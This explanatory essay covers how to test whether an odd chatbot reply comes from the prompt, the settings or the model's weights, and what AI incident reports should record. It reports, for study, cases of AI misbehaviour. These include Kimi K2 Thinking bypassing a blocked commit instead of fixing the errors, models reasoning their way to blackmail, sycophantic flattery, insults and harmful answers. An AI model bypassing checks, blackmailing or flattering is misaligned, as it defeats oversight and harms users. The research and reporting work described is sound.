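If the behaviour returns in half the tries, bad luck in sampling can't be the main explanation. If it returns 3 times in 100, the true rate is probably between 0.6 and 8.5 per cent. If it never returns, the result is harder to interpret, because the original may have been a fluke, the company may have changed the model, or the tester may be missing a saved note or a line of the system prompt.

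Angell and colleagues show how much a single try can miss. They put 313 harmful questions to five open models and counted the questions that got at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 replies at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

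Some of these answers may have been wrongly labelled harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would mark about 63 per cent of the questions through those errors alone. The judge's error rate must have been lower than that on Olmo's replies, but the same check is not possible for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Rare outputs among a billion conversations

Across a billion conversations, an output with a 1 in 10 million chance per conversation appears about 100 times, and people post those outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that alignment training makes undesirable responses atypical, which can make them nearly impossible to observe in testing.

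One viral post reveals little about how often a model produces a behaviour. In a hypothetical case, model A writes a threat in 1 in 10 million conversations and model B in 1 in 10,000. If each has a billion conversations and users post one threat in 50, model A produces about 2 posts and model B about 2,000. The chance of at least one post is 86 per cent for A and practically 100 per cent for B, so seeing one hardly helps to tell the models apart, even though B's rate is a thousand times higher.

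The number of independent posts is much more informative. But people imitate a post once it has spread, and only the company knows how many conversations there were.

Researchers who have the weights can estimate rare rates without millions of tries. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal calculations so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration:

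estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The original model gives answer xᵢ with probability p, and the altered version gives it with probability q. Suppose half the altered version's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as likely as it is under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In the experiments, about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of that size.

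*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find rare outputs by sampling only from the original model and repeatedly shifting effort to unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Goodfire instead amplifies the difference between a model before and after training. In one test, this raised the rate of harmful responses from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. The higher rate gives investigators plenty of examples to read, but it isn't the rate users would see.

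Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test set, fit a line to the ten highest on a transformed scale, and extend the line to predict the worst prompt in a larger set. They also applied this method to 100,000 system prompts that set a model up as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. The aim was to predict the highest probability of a misaligned answer under any of these prompts on a multiple-choice question, such as one about avoiding being shut down. The predicted probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in cases where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the likelier one.

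These forecasts assume that the test prompts resemble the ones people will use. That assumption is risky when a screenshot goes viral, because people start sending unusual prompts once they learn that those prompts work.

### Changing one factor at a time

Once a tester has a stable rate, the next step is to change one part of the request and measure the rate again. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example with a word problem. The model gave the same answer to the original problem in all five samples. Removing the puzzle's size and working rates changed one of the five answers, removing a request to convert the units changed all five, and removing an instruction to report a smaller number than it had calculated changed none. By the formula for clean tries, seeing no changes in five samples rules out only flip rates above 45 per cent.

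*Model Incrimination* recommends first reading the model's written reasoning for possible causes, then testing them by changing the environment. A test can also vary a factor gradually. In a case described in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a file to a project, but existing errors in the code blocked the commit. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the block instead of fixing the errors. If it was avoiding work, fewer errors should have led to fewer workarounds, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors.

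An edit can give misleading results if it removes only part of a factor or also changes something else. For example, deleting a paragraph about a company's surveillance business also makes the prompt shorter and less alarming. Replacing the paragraph with dull text of the same length is a better control.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause. If a system prompt and a saved note about the user are each enough to produce an odd reply, deleting only one of them changes nothing. A tester who tried each deletion separately would wrongly conclude that neither causes the reply.

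Aditya and Gerson, who study how to diagnose model behaviour, found a milder version of this problem. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose files showed that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed the surveillance to investors in 65 per cent of runs, but never did so when ordinary content replaced the surveillance material. Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate to 35 per cent, a drop about three times as large as any other single change produced. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several factors together. Changing the country to Sweden made no difference by itself, but lowered the rate once several other factors were gone.

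### A two-by-two example

A factorial design tests every combination of the factors. With two factors that each have two settings, there are four combinations. In this invented example, a chatbot insulted a user, and a tester reruns the conversation 1,000 times in each combination:

| | Default temperature | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt present | 20% | 6% |
| System prompt absent | 4% | 1% |

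The main effect of a factor is its average effect across the settings of the other factor. Adding the system prompt raises the rate of insults by 16 percentage points at the default temperature and by 5 at the low one, so its main effect is 10.5 points. Raising the temperature from low to default adds 14 points with the prompt and 3 without it, so the main effect of temperature is 8.5 points.

The interaction measures how much one factor's effect depends on the other:

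interaction = (20 − 4) − (6 − 1) = 11 points

An interaction of zero would mean that the prompt added the same number of points at both temperatures. Here the prompt adds most of its points at the default temperature, so "the prompt adds 10.5 points" is a poor summary that is true at neither temperature. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses the same calculations with three factors. It replaces or removes the topic, the action and a specific detail in harmful requests.

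The size of the interaction between prompt and temperature depends on the scale used to measure it. In odds, 20 per cent is 0.25 and 4 per cent is about 0.042, so the prompt multiplies the odds by 6 at the default temperature. At the low temperature it multiplies them by about 6.3. The interaction nearly disappears on this scale because the effects of the two factors multiply rather than add. Anyone reporting an interaction should state which scale they used.

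The lower row is the most relevant to the weights. Without the system prompt, the model still insults the user in 4 per cent of runs, or 1 per cent at the low temperature. The prompt makes the insults much more frequent, but the weights and the remaining conversation can produce them without it.

Detecting an interaction takes many runs. With 1,000 runs per combination, the 11-point interaction has a margin of error of about 3 points. With 50 runs per combination, the margin would be about 14 points, too wide to tell whether there was an interaction.

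The number of combinations doubles with each new factor. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent. The components' separate effects explained about 92 per cent of the variation in the scores. Adding every pairwise interaction improved the fit slightly but worsened predictions for combinations left out of the fitting. A tester with limited data should therefore look for the few interactions that seem likely beforehand.

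Prompt and temperature are a good pair to test together. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) found that the system prompt affects code generation differently under random sampling than under greedy decoding. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an influential study averaged its temperature results across prompting styles, which could have hidden such an effect. On the newest commercial models, where users can't set the temperature, a tester can vary reasoning effort instead.

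### Swapping the model

Sending other models the same request at matched settings shows whether the conversation would provoke insults from any model or only from this one. In the funding-email test, DeepSeek v3.2 never disclosed the problem to investors, so the files alone did not determine Kimi's behaviour.

An earlier version of the same model is often the best comparison, because fewer things differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) studies methods that search automatically for differences in behaviour between two models. Standard evaluations detect only the behaviours their designers thought to test, so they can miss odd behaviour that is new in the later version.

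### Finding where the text turned

A long reply may start normally and then go wrong. To find the turning point, a tester can resample after each sentence, as in the experiments on forking tokens, and calculate

shift at sentence i = P(behaviour | text up to i) − P(behaviour | text up to i − 1)

A large positive shift means the sentence made the behaviour much more likely. Testing every step of a 200-turn agent run with 100 samples per step would take 20,000 continuations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests something like a binary search instead. The tester restarts from the middle, then from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about eight restart points and 800 continuations.

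Binary search works well only if the behaviour has a clear turning point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They selected cases where the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint, then put longer and longer portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually as they added more of the reasoning, so no single sentence was responsible.

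Macar and colleagues also applied resampling to the blackmail scenario from *Agentic Misalignment*. They took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences that planned the blackmail affected the outcome more than sentences about the model's own survival, which had a negligible effect. A reader who blamed the blackmail on a striking line about survival would therefore probably be wrong.

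Inserting handwritten sentences into the model's reasoning had little effect on the outcome. Replacement sentences that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. So if a tester adds a line of doubt by hand and sees no change, doubt may still affect the behaviour.

Token probabilities can show how surprising the turn was. Suppose the first word of an insult has a 1 in 50 chance with the system prompt and 1 in 5,000 without it. The prompt made that word 100 times as likely, which the tester can learn without sampling any replies. Jones and colleagues similarly calculate the probability of one fixed harmful output in a single pass through the model. Their method misses answers that give the same information in different words, so it can greatly underestimate the rate of a behaviour.

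Developers can also look inside the model. One method, described on OpenAI's alignment blog, compares several continuations of the same text, some with the behaviour and some without, to find internal features that may cause it. Interpretability tools don't yet replace the simpler tests. When Anthropic gave an AI investigator three such tools and asked it to predict which features of a prompt drove a behaviour, none of them improved on reading the transcript alone.

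### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI ran this kind of investigation after its models began often mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4.

The first clue pointed to a system prompt. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt described a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. The rate of mentions was therefore about 78 times that of other traffic:

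(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games. The prompt's general description of a playful style also doesn't explain why the model mentions goblins in particular.

OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

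Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the setting in which the model learned it. OpenAI suggests that some goblin-filled answers later became training examples, and it found many of them in the data for GPT-5.5.

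GPT-5.5's behaviour is also strong evidence that the prompt alone does not explain the goblin mentions. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy.

The prompt and the weights both belong in the answer. This invented example assumes that training doubled the rate and that the prompt multiplies it by 78:

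| Goblin mentions per 100,000 responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Without Nerdy | 1 | 2 |
| With Nerdy | 78 | 156 |

Removing the prompt from the trained model would prevent 154 of the 156 mentions, and undoing the training would prevent 78. These add up to 232, more than the total, because about half of the mentions (77) needed both the prompt and the training. It therefore makes no sense to divide the 156 mentions into a share for the prompt and a share for the weights.

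OpenAI's evidence for the role of training is good but incomplete. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If later models mention fewer goblins, it will be hard to tell how much each change contributed. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without, would measure the reward's effect directly.

OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblin habit, so it added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction. Running the same tasks with and without the instruction shows how much of the habit it was suppressing.

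### GPT-4o's sycophancy

A year earlier, an OpenAI employee had blamed the prompt too quickly in a similar case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Willison (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI as saying that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, but had found an antidote. Willison compared the prompts from before and after this fix. The older one included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", which seemed to explain the behaviour.

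Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the line wasn't the cause, and that others reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. The comparison showed only what OpenAI had changed to reduce the flattery. Finding what caused the flattery would have required the prompt from before 24 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour mainly to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so this may be another interaction that individual tests missed. OpenAI also saw saved memories worsen the sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that they increased it broadly.

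In both cases, a new instruction quickly reduced a habit that came largely from training. Fixing a problem by changing the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt caused it.

### What outside testers can't replay

OpenAI could investigate the goblins because it had the training data, the reward signals and the old models. Outsiders have none of these, and several leading companies have also restricted the simpler tests.

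Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, as well as Gemini 3.6 Flash, reject requests in which the developer has written the start of the reply, so an outsider can't cut off a strange answer partway and sample new endings. An outsider can still resample from the user's last message, but this regenerates the whole answer and can't locate the sentence where the original became strange.

Editing the earlier conversation has become harder too. Claude's API returns a model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the developer sends back with the next message. As Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains, the API now checks whether the system prompt, tools or messages before a block have changed, and returns an error if they have. The check applies to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1 it applies only to accounts created since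 31 August 2026.

Developers can instead drop the affected reasoning, and the edited request is then accepted. But this changes both the edited line and the model's access to its earlier reasoning. A fair test would also drop the reasoning from the unedited conversation, although neither version would then reproduce the original. Testers can still change the system prompt freely at the start of a new conversation, before any reasoning exists.

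Swapping models mid-conversation has the same problem. Opus 5.5 can read reasoning from Opus 5 but not from any Fable or Mythos model, and the API removes any reasoning the new model can't read and returns no error. On several of the newest models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use it, so someone who shares a complete transcript with a researcher can't pass on the reasoning.

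The encryption also stops outsiders from reading the model's reasoning for clues, and Opus 5.5 may decline requests to repeat it in an answer. Anthropic wants to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's outputs. A user could edit the text before a block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The concern is credible, but a researcher who wants to test the effect of one line has to make the same kind of edit.

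Finally, the model may no longer be available to test. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on 27 April 2025 and began restoring the old model the next day, so outsiders had about three days to test the model with its original prompt. The quick withdrawal protected users, but nobody outside OpenAI can now measure how often that version flattered people or try it with a different prompt. With an open model, anyone who saved the weights can still rerun an old transcript years later.

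## What an incident report should record

When a company withdraws a model or changes its hidden instructions, investigators have to rely on what people wrote down at the time. Even careful reports often leave out facts needed for a test. In *Gemini Model General Hallucination, Sycophancy, and System Instructions Non-Adherence*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that Gemini gave up its position and invented facts whenever the user disagreed, despite written instructions to be blunt. The user quoted those instructions in Turkish and English and listed four steps for reproducing the problem.

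Mustansir, who replied to the complaint, tried the instructions with Gemini 3.5 Flash in the API and AI Studio and could not reproduce the problem. The complaint didn't include the interface or model, so Mustansir had to ask. The user was using the same model in the Gemini web app, with the thinking level set to Standard. An app and an API can put different hidden text in front of a conversation, so failing to reproduce a problem in one doesn't refute a complaint about the other. The user blamed the way the web app handles instructions, which is plausible, but the complaint didn't include an actual conversation (one of the steps was to ask a question about any topic), and neither person said how many times they had tried.

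### What existing schemes ask for

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most of the systems collect only the model's name, or leave the other details to free text. Even the researchers' checklist for comparing the forms has no separate entry for the system prompt, the sampling settings or the number of attempts.

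The AI Incident Database mainly collects incidents that have appeared in the news, so the detail in a record depends on what a journalist found out. One of its records on ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024 is a copy of Decrypt's *ChatGPT Went ‘Off the Rails’ With Wild Hallucinations* (2024). The article describes a screenshot in which a user asked for a synonym for "overgrown" and got a loop of more than 30 repeats. It doesn't give the settings or the number of tries behind each screenshot, and a reader could easily have blamed the loop on a low temperature. The record includes the real cause, faulty kernels, only because OpenAI explained it afterwards.

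The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, wants countries to collect comparable reports of AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for these reports. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The system's name and version, the date and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional.

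The OECD's form also has a box to tick if the incident is linked to the AI model and another if it is linked to the training data, each with room for a short explanation. It has no field for the prompt or the settings, so a submitter can blame the model without supplying the facts needed to test that claim. The framework is mainly meant to help policymakers track harms, and it is better suited to that than to attribution.

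The form that Longpre and colleagues built, also called FLARE-AI, comes closest to what an attribution needs. It requires only six fields, but a reporter can add a session identifier, steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence files and statistics. The sample report in the paper is less precise than the form allows. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected version, but the results it describes come from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. It also gives the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", with no count.

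The European Union has separate incident forms for two kinds of AI. The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) covers systems such as those that screen job applicants. It has fields for the software version and serial number, but only one free-text box for what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause.

The Commission published the other form, for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the information that developers should report under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes the model involved, the chain of events, a description of the evidence and a root cause analysis. That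 analysis should cover the outputs that led to the incident and "the inputs used", which ought to include a system prompt.

California's SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires much less. Its reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same four items (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). Neither list includes the model's name, although a state could add its own fields.

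Both state laws cover only "critical safety incidents". The definition in a California State Assembly analysis begins with unauthorised access to a model's weights, so an abusive reply to a student would probably not qualify.

| Scheme | Model version | System prompt | Settings | Transcript | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Optional | No field | No field | Supporting material of any kind | No field |
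| FLARE-AI | Part of identifying the system | Only as a possible cause | None listed | Optional evidence files | Optional statistics |
| EU draft form, high-risk systems | Yes | No field | No field | Free-text description | Number of users affected instead |
| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Model involved | Under "inputs used" | Not named | Description of outputs | Related patterns and near misses |
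| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### A minimum record

Nine entries would prevent most of the mistaken attributions that come from missing facts:

| Field | Error it prevents | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model identifier and host | Blaming one model for another's reply | Provider; a developer using the API knows part of it |
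| Interface and product version | Testing the API when the fault was in the app | User |
| Date, time and time zone | Testing a system that has since changed | User |
| Full context, including system prompt, saved notes and tool output | Mistaking an instruction for a habit of the model | User for the visible part, provider for the rest |
| Entered and effective settings | Explaining a reply by a temperature that never applied | User for entered, provider for effective |
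| Reasoning effort | Treating the effect of a lower effort level as a change in the weights | User if they chose it, provider if it was a default |
| Request identifier | Examining the wrong conversation in the logs | Developer using the API, or provider |
| Attempts made, and attempts showing the behaviour | Mistaking a fluke for a habit, or a habit for a fluke | Whoever ran them |
| Edits to the transcript | Judging a reply without the text that led to it | User |

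The date of an incident alone may not identify which version of the software was running. On 10 April 2026, version 2.1.101 of Anthropic's Claude Code fixed the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. Someone who had not updated could presumably still have encountered the bug a week later.

"Default" is also a poor entry for reasoning effort. In late April 2026, Claude Code defaulted to xhigh for Opus 4.7 and high for other models. Two people who wrote "default" could have used different levels, and so could one person who used Opus 4.6 before and after 7 April.

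The report should record how many attempts were made and how many produced the behaviour. A person who tried 50 times and posted the one success should record 1 in 50. Each attempt should start a new conversation, because a retry in the same chat has the earlier reply in its context. When investigators rerun the prompt, they should leave the original incident out of the count, since it was selected for being odd. If none of 20 reruns reproduces the behaviour, the result is 0 in 20. Including the original would make it 1 in 21, a rate of about 5 per cent that the reruns don't support.

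How often a behaviour occurs also affects how serious an incident is. Academic researchers pointed out to Longpre and colleagues that sycophancy can seem minor in one conversation but be severe at scale.

It would also help to record the date the behaviour first became public, because after that date other people may be copying the prompt and the company may have started to fix the problem. Of the forms that Longpre and colleagues compared, only those from Google and CERT, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, include a question about whether the problem is already public.

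A form should not require users to supply facts that only the provider holds, such as the version of the weights behind a product's name, the hidden part of the prompt, the effective settings, any switch to another model and any server fault. Users who have to answer may guess, or ask the chatbot, which can invent an answer. FLARE-AI offers "unknown" as a choice for the model, and the same choice makes sense for the hidden parts of the context. If the user reaches the model through another company's app, that company has to supply its system prompt and tool output, while the model's host supplies the effective settings.

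Providers also have to preserve the evidence they hold. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), providers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities before they alter a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later work on the causes. The guidance gives configuration changes and edits to log files as examples. A chatbot company could adopt a similar rule and save the old prompt, settings and model version before fixing anything. Under the Code of Practice, developers of general-purpose models should keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years.

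### A worked report

In this invented incident, a customer asks an airline's chatbot about a late refund. It replies, "People like you are the reason we have delays. Stop wasting our time." The airline, Northwing, accesses the underlying model, Heron 3, through a reseller. The customer fills in what they can of the report, and the companies add the rest.

| Field | From the customer | Added by the companies |
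|---|---|---|
| Model and host | "The Northwing chatbot" | heron-3-2026-09-14, through the reseller |
| Interface | Northwing phone app, version 8.2 | Confirmed |
| Time | 9 November 2026, 18:42 GMT | Confirmed from the logs |
| Context | Five messages, copied as text | System prompt, version 31; customer record fetched by a tool, with the staff note "Rude. Don't waste time on this one." |
| Settings | None visible | Temperature 0.2 entered, 1.0 effective |
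| Reasoning effort | None visible | Low, by default |
| Request identifier | Unknown | nw-58213 |
| Attempts | 3 new chats, no insults | 200 exact reruns, 14 with insults |
| Edits | Booking number removed | Booking number restored for the reruns |

The customer's column shows only that this happened once. The companies' 200 reruns put the rate at 7 per cent, with a plausible range of about 4 to 11 per cent. At a rate of 7 per cent, there is an 80 per cent chance that the reply won't appear in three tries, so the three clean retries mean little.

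Northwing then replaces the staff note with dull text of the same length. None of 200 reruns contains an insult, so the true rate is unlikely to be above about 1.5 per cent. Finally, it sends the original request to another company's model at the same temperature, and 11 of 200 replies are insulting.

A fair conclusion would be: "At temperature 1.0 and low effort, Heron 3 insulted the customer in 14 of 200 reruns. The behaviour depended on a hostile staff note in the customer's record. Another model reacted to the note at a similar rate." The remedy is to keep such notes out of the context. Switching to the other model would probably not help. Without the entry for effective settings, Northwing would have believed that Heron 3 insulted customers even at a temperature of 0.2, a setting nobody had tested.

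### Wording for conclusions

The wording of a conclusion should match the tests behind it. These five grades run from the weakest claim about the weights to the strongest:

1. "Observed once, cause unknown" fits a genuine transcript that nobody has rerun.
2. "Reproduced in 14 of 200 attempts" fits a behaviour that returned when someone sent the exact request again under recorded settings.
3. "Depends on the staff note", or on the temperature or the host, requires a test that changed this factor, left the others alone and found a clear difference in the rate.
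4. "More common in this model than in others" requires the same request to other models at matched settings, with enough runs to rule out chance.
5. "Attributed to the weights" requires the difference to persist over a stated range of prompts and on more than one properly working server. A developer can also earn this wording by showing that a change in training produced the behaviour.

A screenshot that nobody has checked falls below the first grade and should be worded as "a user reports". If the behaviour doesn't return, the conclusion should be "not reproduced in 200 attempts", with the interface and settings. The reply in the Gemini thread did this fairly well, naming the model and both interfaces but leaving out the number of tries.

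The third and fifth grades can both apply to one behaviour. OpenAI's goblin mentions depended heavily on the Nerdy prompt, but training had also made them more common when the prompt was absent. In such a case, a report should give both findings, because "caused by the prompt" alone would suggest that deleting the prompt solved the problem.

Companies should meet the same standard when they play an incident down. Google called Gemini's "please die" message "an isolated incident". That claim needed to be backed by a number of reruns just as much as the claim "Gemini threatens its users" would.

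### Privacy, secrecy and speed

A full transcript may reveal a person's health, family or work, and saved notes can contain things the user has forgotten sharing. With a request identifier, the provider can find the conversation in its own logs, so the user doesn't have to publish it. But the identifier can lead the provider to the user's account, which is a drawback for someone who wants to report anonymously. Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports.

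A report can give different readers different amounts of detail. FLARE-AI's design gives developers the full technical details but gives incident databases only the public information. Users can also black out names, as long as they mark each change. The provider should rerun the original text, because a removed name or number might have affected the reply.

Some evidence should never go into an ordinary report. If a model produces child sexual abuse material, possessing or submitting a copy may be illegal. FLARE-AI blocks such reports and directs people to the proper authorities.

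Companies may not want to publish their system prompts, because they treat them as trade secrets or worry that publishing safety instructions will help people get round them. A company could instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the prompt that changes if anyone alters a single character. Outsiders could then check whether two incidents happened under the same prompt without reading it. The company would have to compute the hash before adding details such as the date or the user's name, or nearly every conversation would have a different hash.

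Regulators could read the full prompt in confidence. California and New York already exempt reports of critical safety incidents from their public-records laws. Members of the public can also file confidentially in California, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the public will see only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Nobody outside the government could use these summaries to check a company's claim that the prompt, not the model, caused the behaviour.

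Detailed forms also take time to fill in. The systems that Longpre and colleagues compared range from 7 fields to 53. Security researchers told them that too many required fields would discourage reports, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. The worry is reasonable but rests on consultations with experts. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether their own form leads to more reports, leaving that to future work.

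The software already has most of this information, so much of the reporting burden is avoidable. A "report this reply" button could attach the model identifier, interface, time, effective settings, effort level and request identifier. The user would then only have to count attempts and mark any edits. Several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a similar feature, an automatically generated link that identifies a session.

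The most serious objection to a strict standard is that it could keep the first people who notice a problem from reporting it. In February 2024, ChatGPT users posted screenshots that were useful even though they lacked almost every field in the minimum record. According to Decrypt, OpenAI announced that it had identified the issue 17 minutes after it began looking into the reports. The screenshots would not have helped if users had waited until they could document the effective settings.

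But that fault was obvious and affected many people at once. The complaints about Claude Code in 2026 were much easier to mistake for ordinary grumbling, and detail is most valuable in reports that are easy to dismiss. Anthropic credits the people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online with making it possible to find and fix the faults.

To keep early warnings, reporting rules should require evidence for a conclusion but not for filing a report. Most of the legal schemes already allow for this. The European Commission's draft guidance accepts an incomplete first report if the deadline requires one. The Code of Practice lets developers leave the root cause analysis out of their initial report, with the final version due within 60 days of resolving the incident. New York's 72-hour limit can start as soon as a developer has facts that support a "reasonable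 belief" that an incident has occurred, well before anyone is likely to know the cause.

Developers may never correct the first explanation in a quick report. California and New York allow them to amend a report when they learn more, but don't require it. A developer who writes "caused by a prompt error" on the third day can leave that on file even if later tests suggest the weights were the cause. "Observed once, cause unknown" is just as quick to write, and it will still be accurate if the explanation changes.
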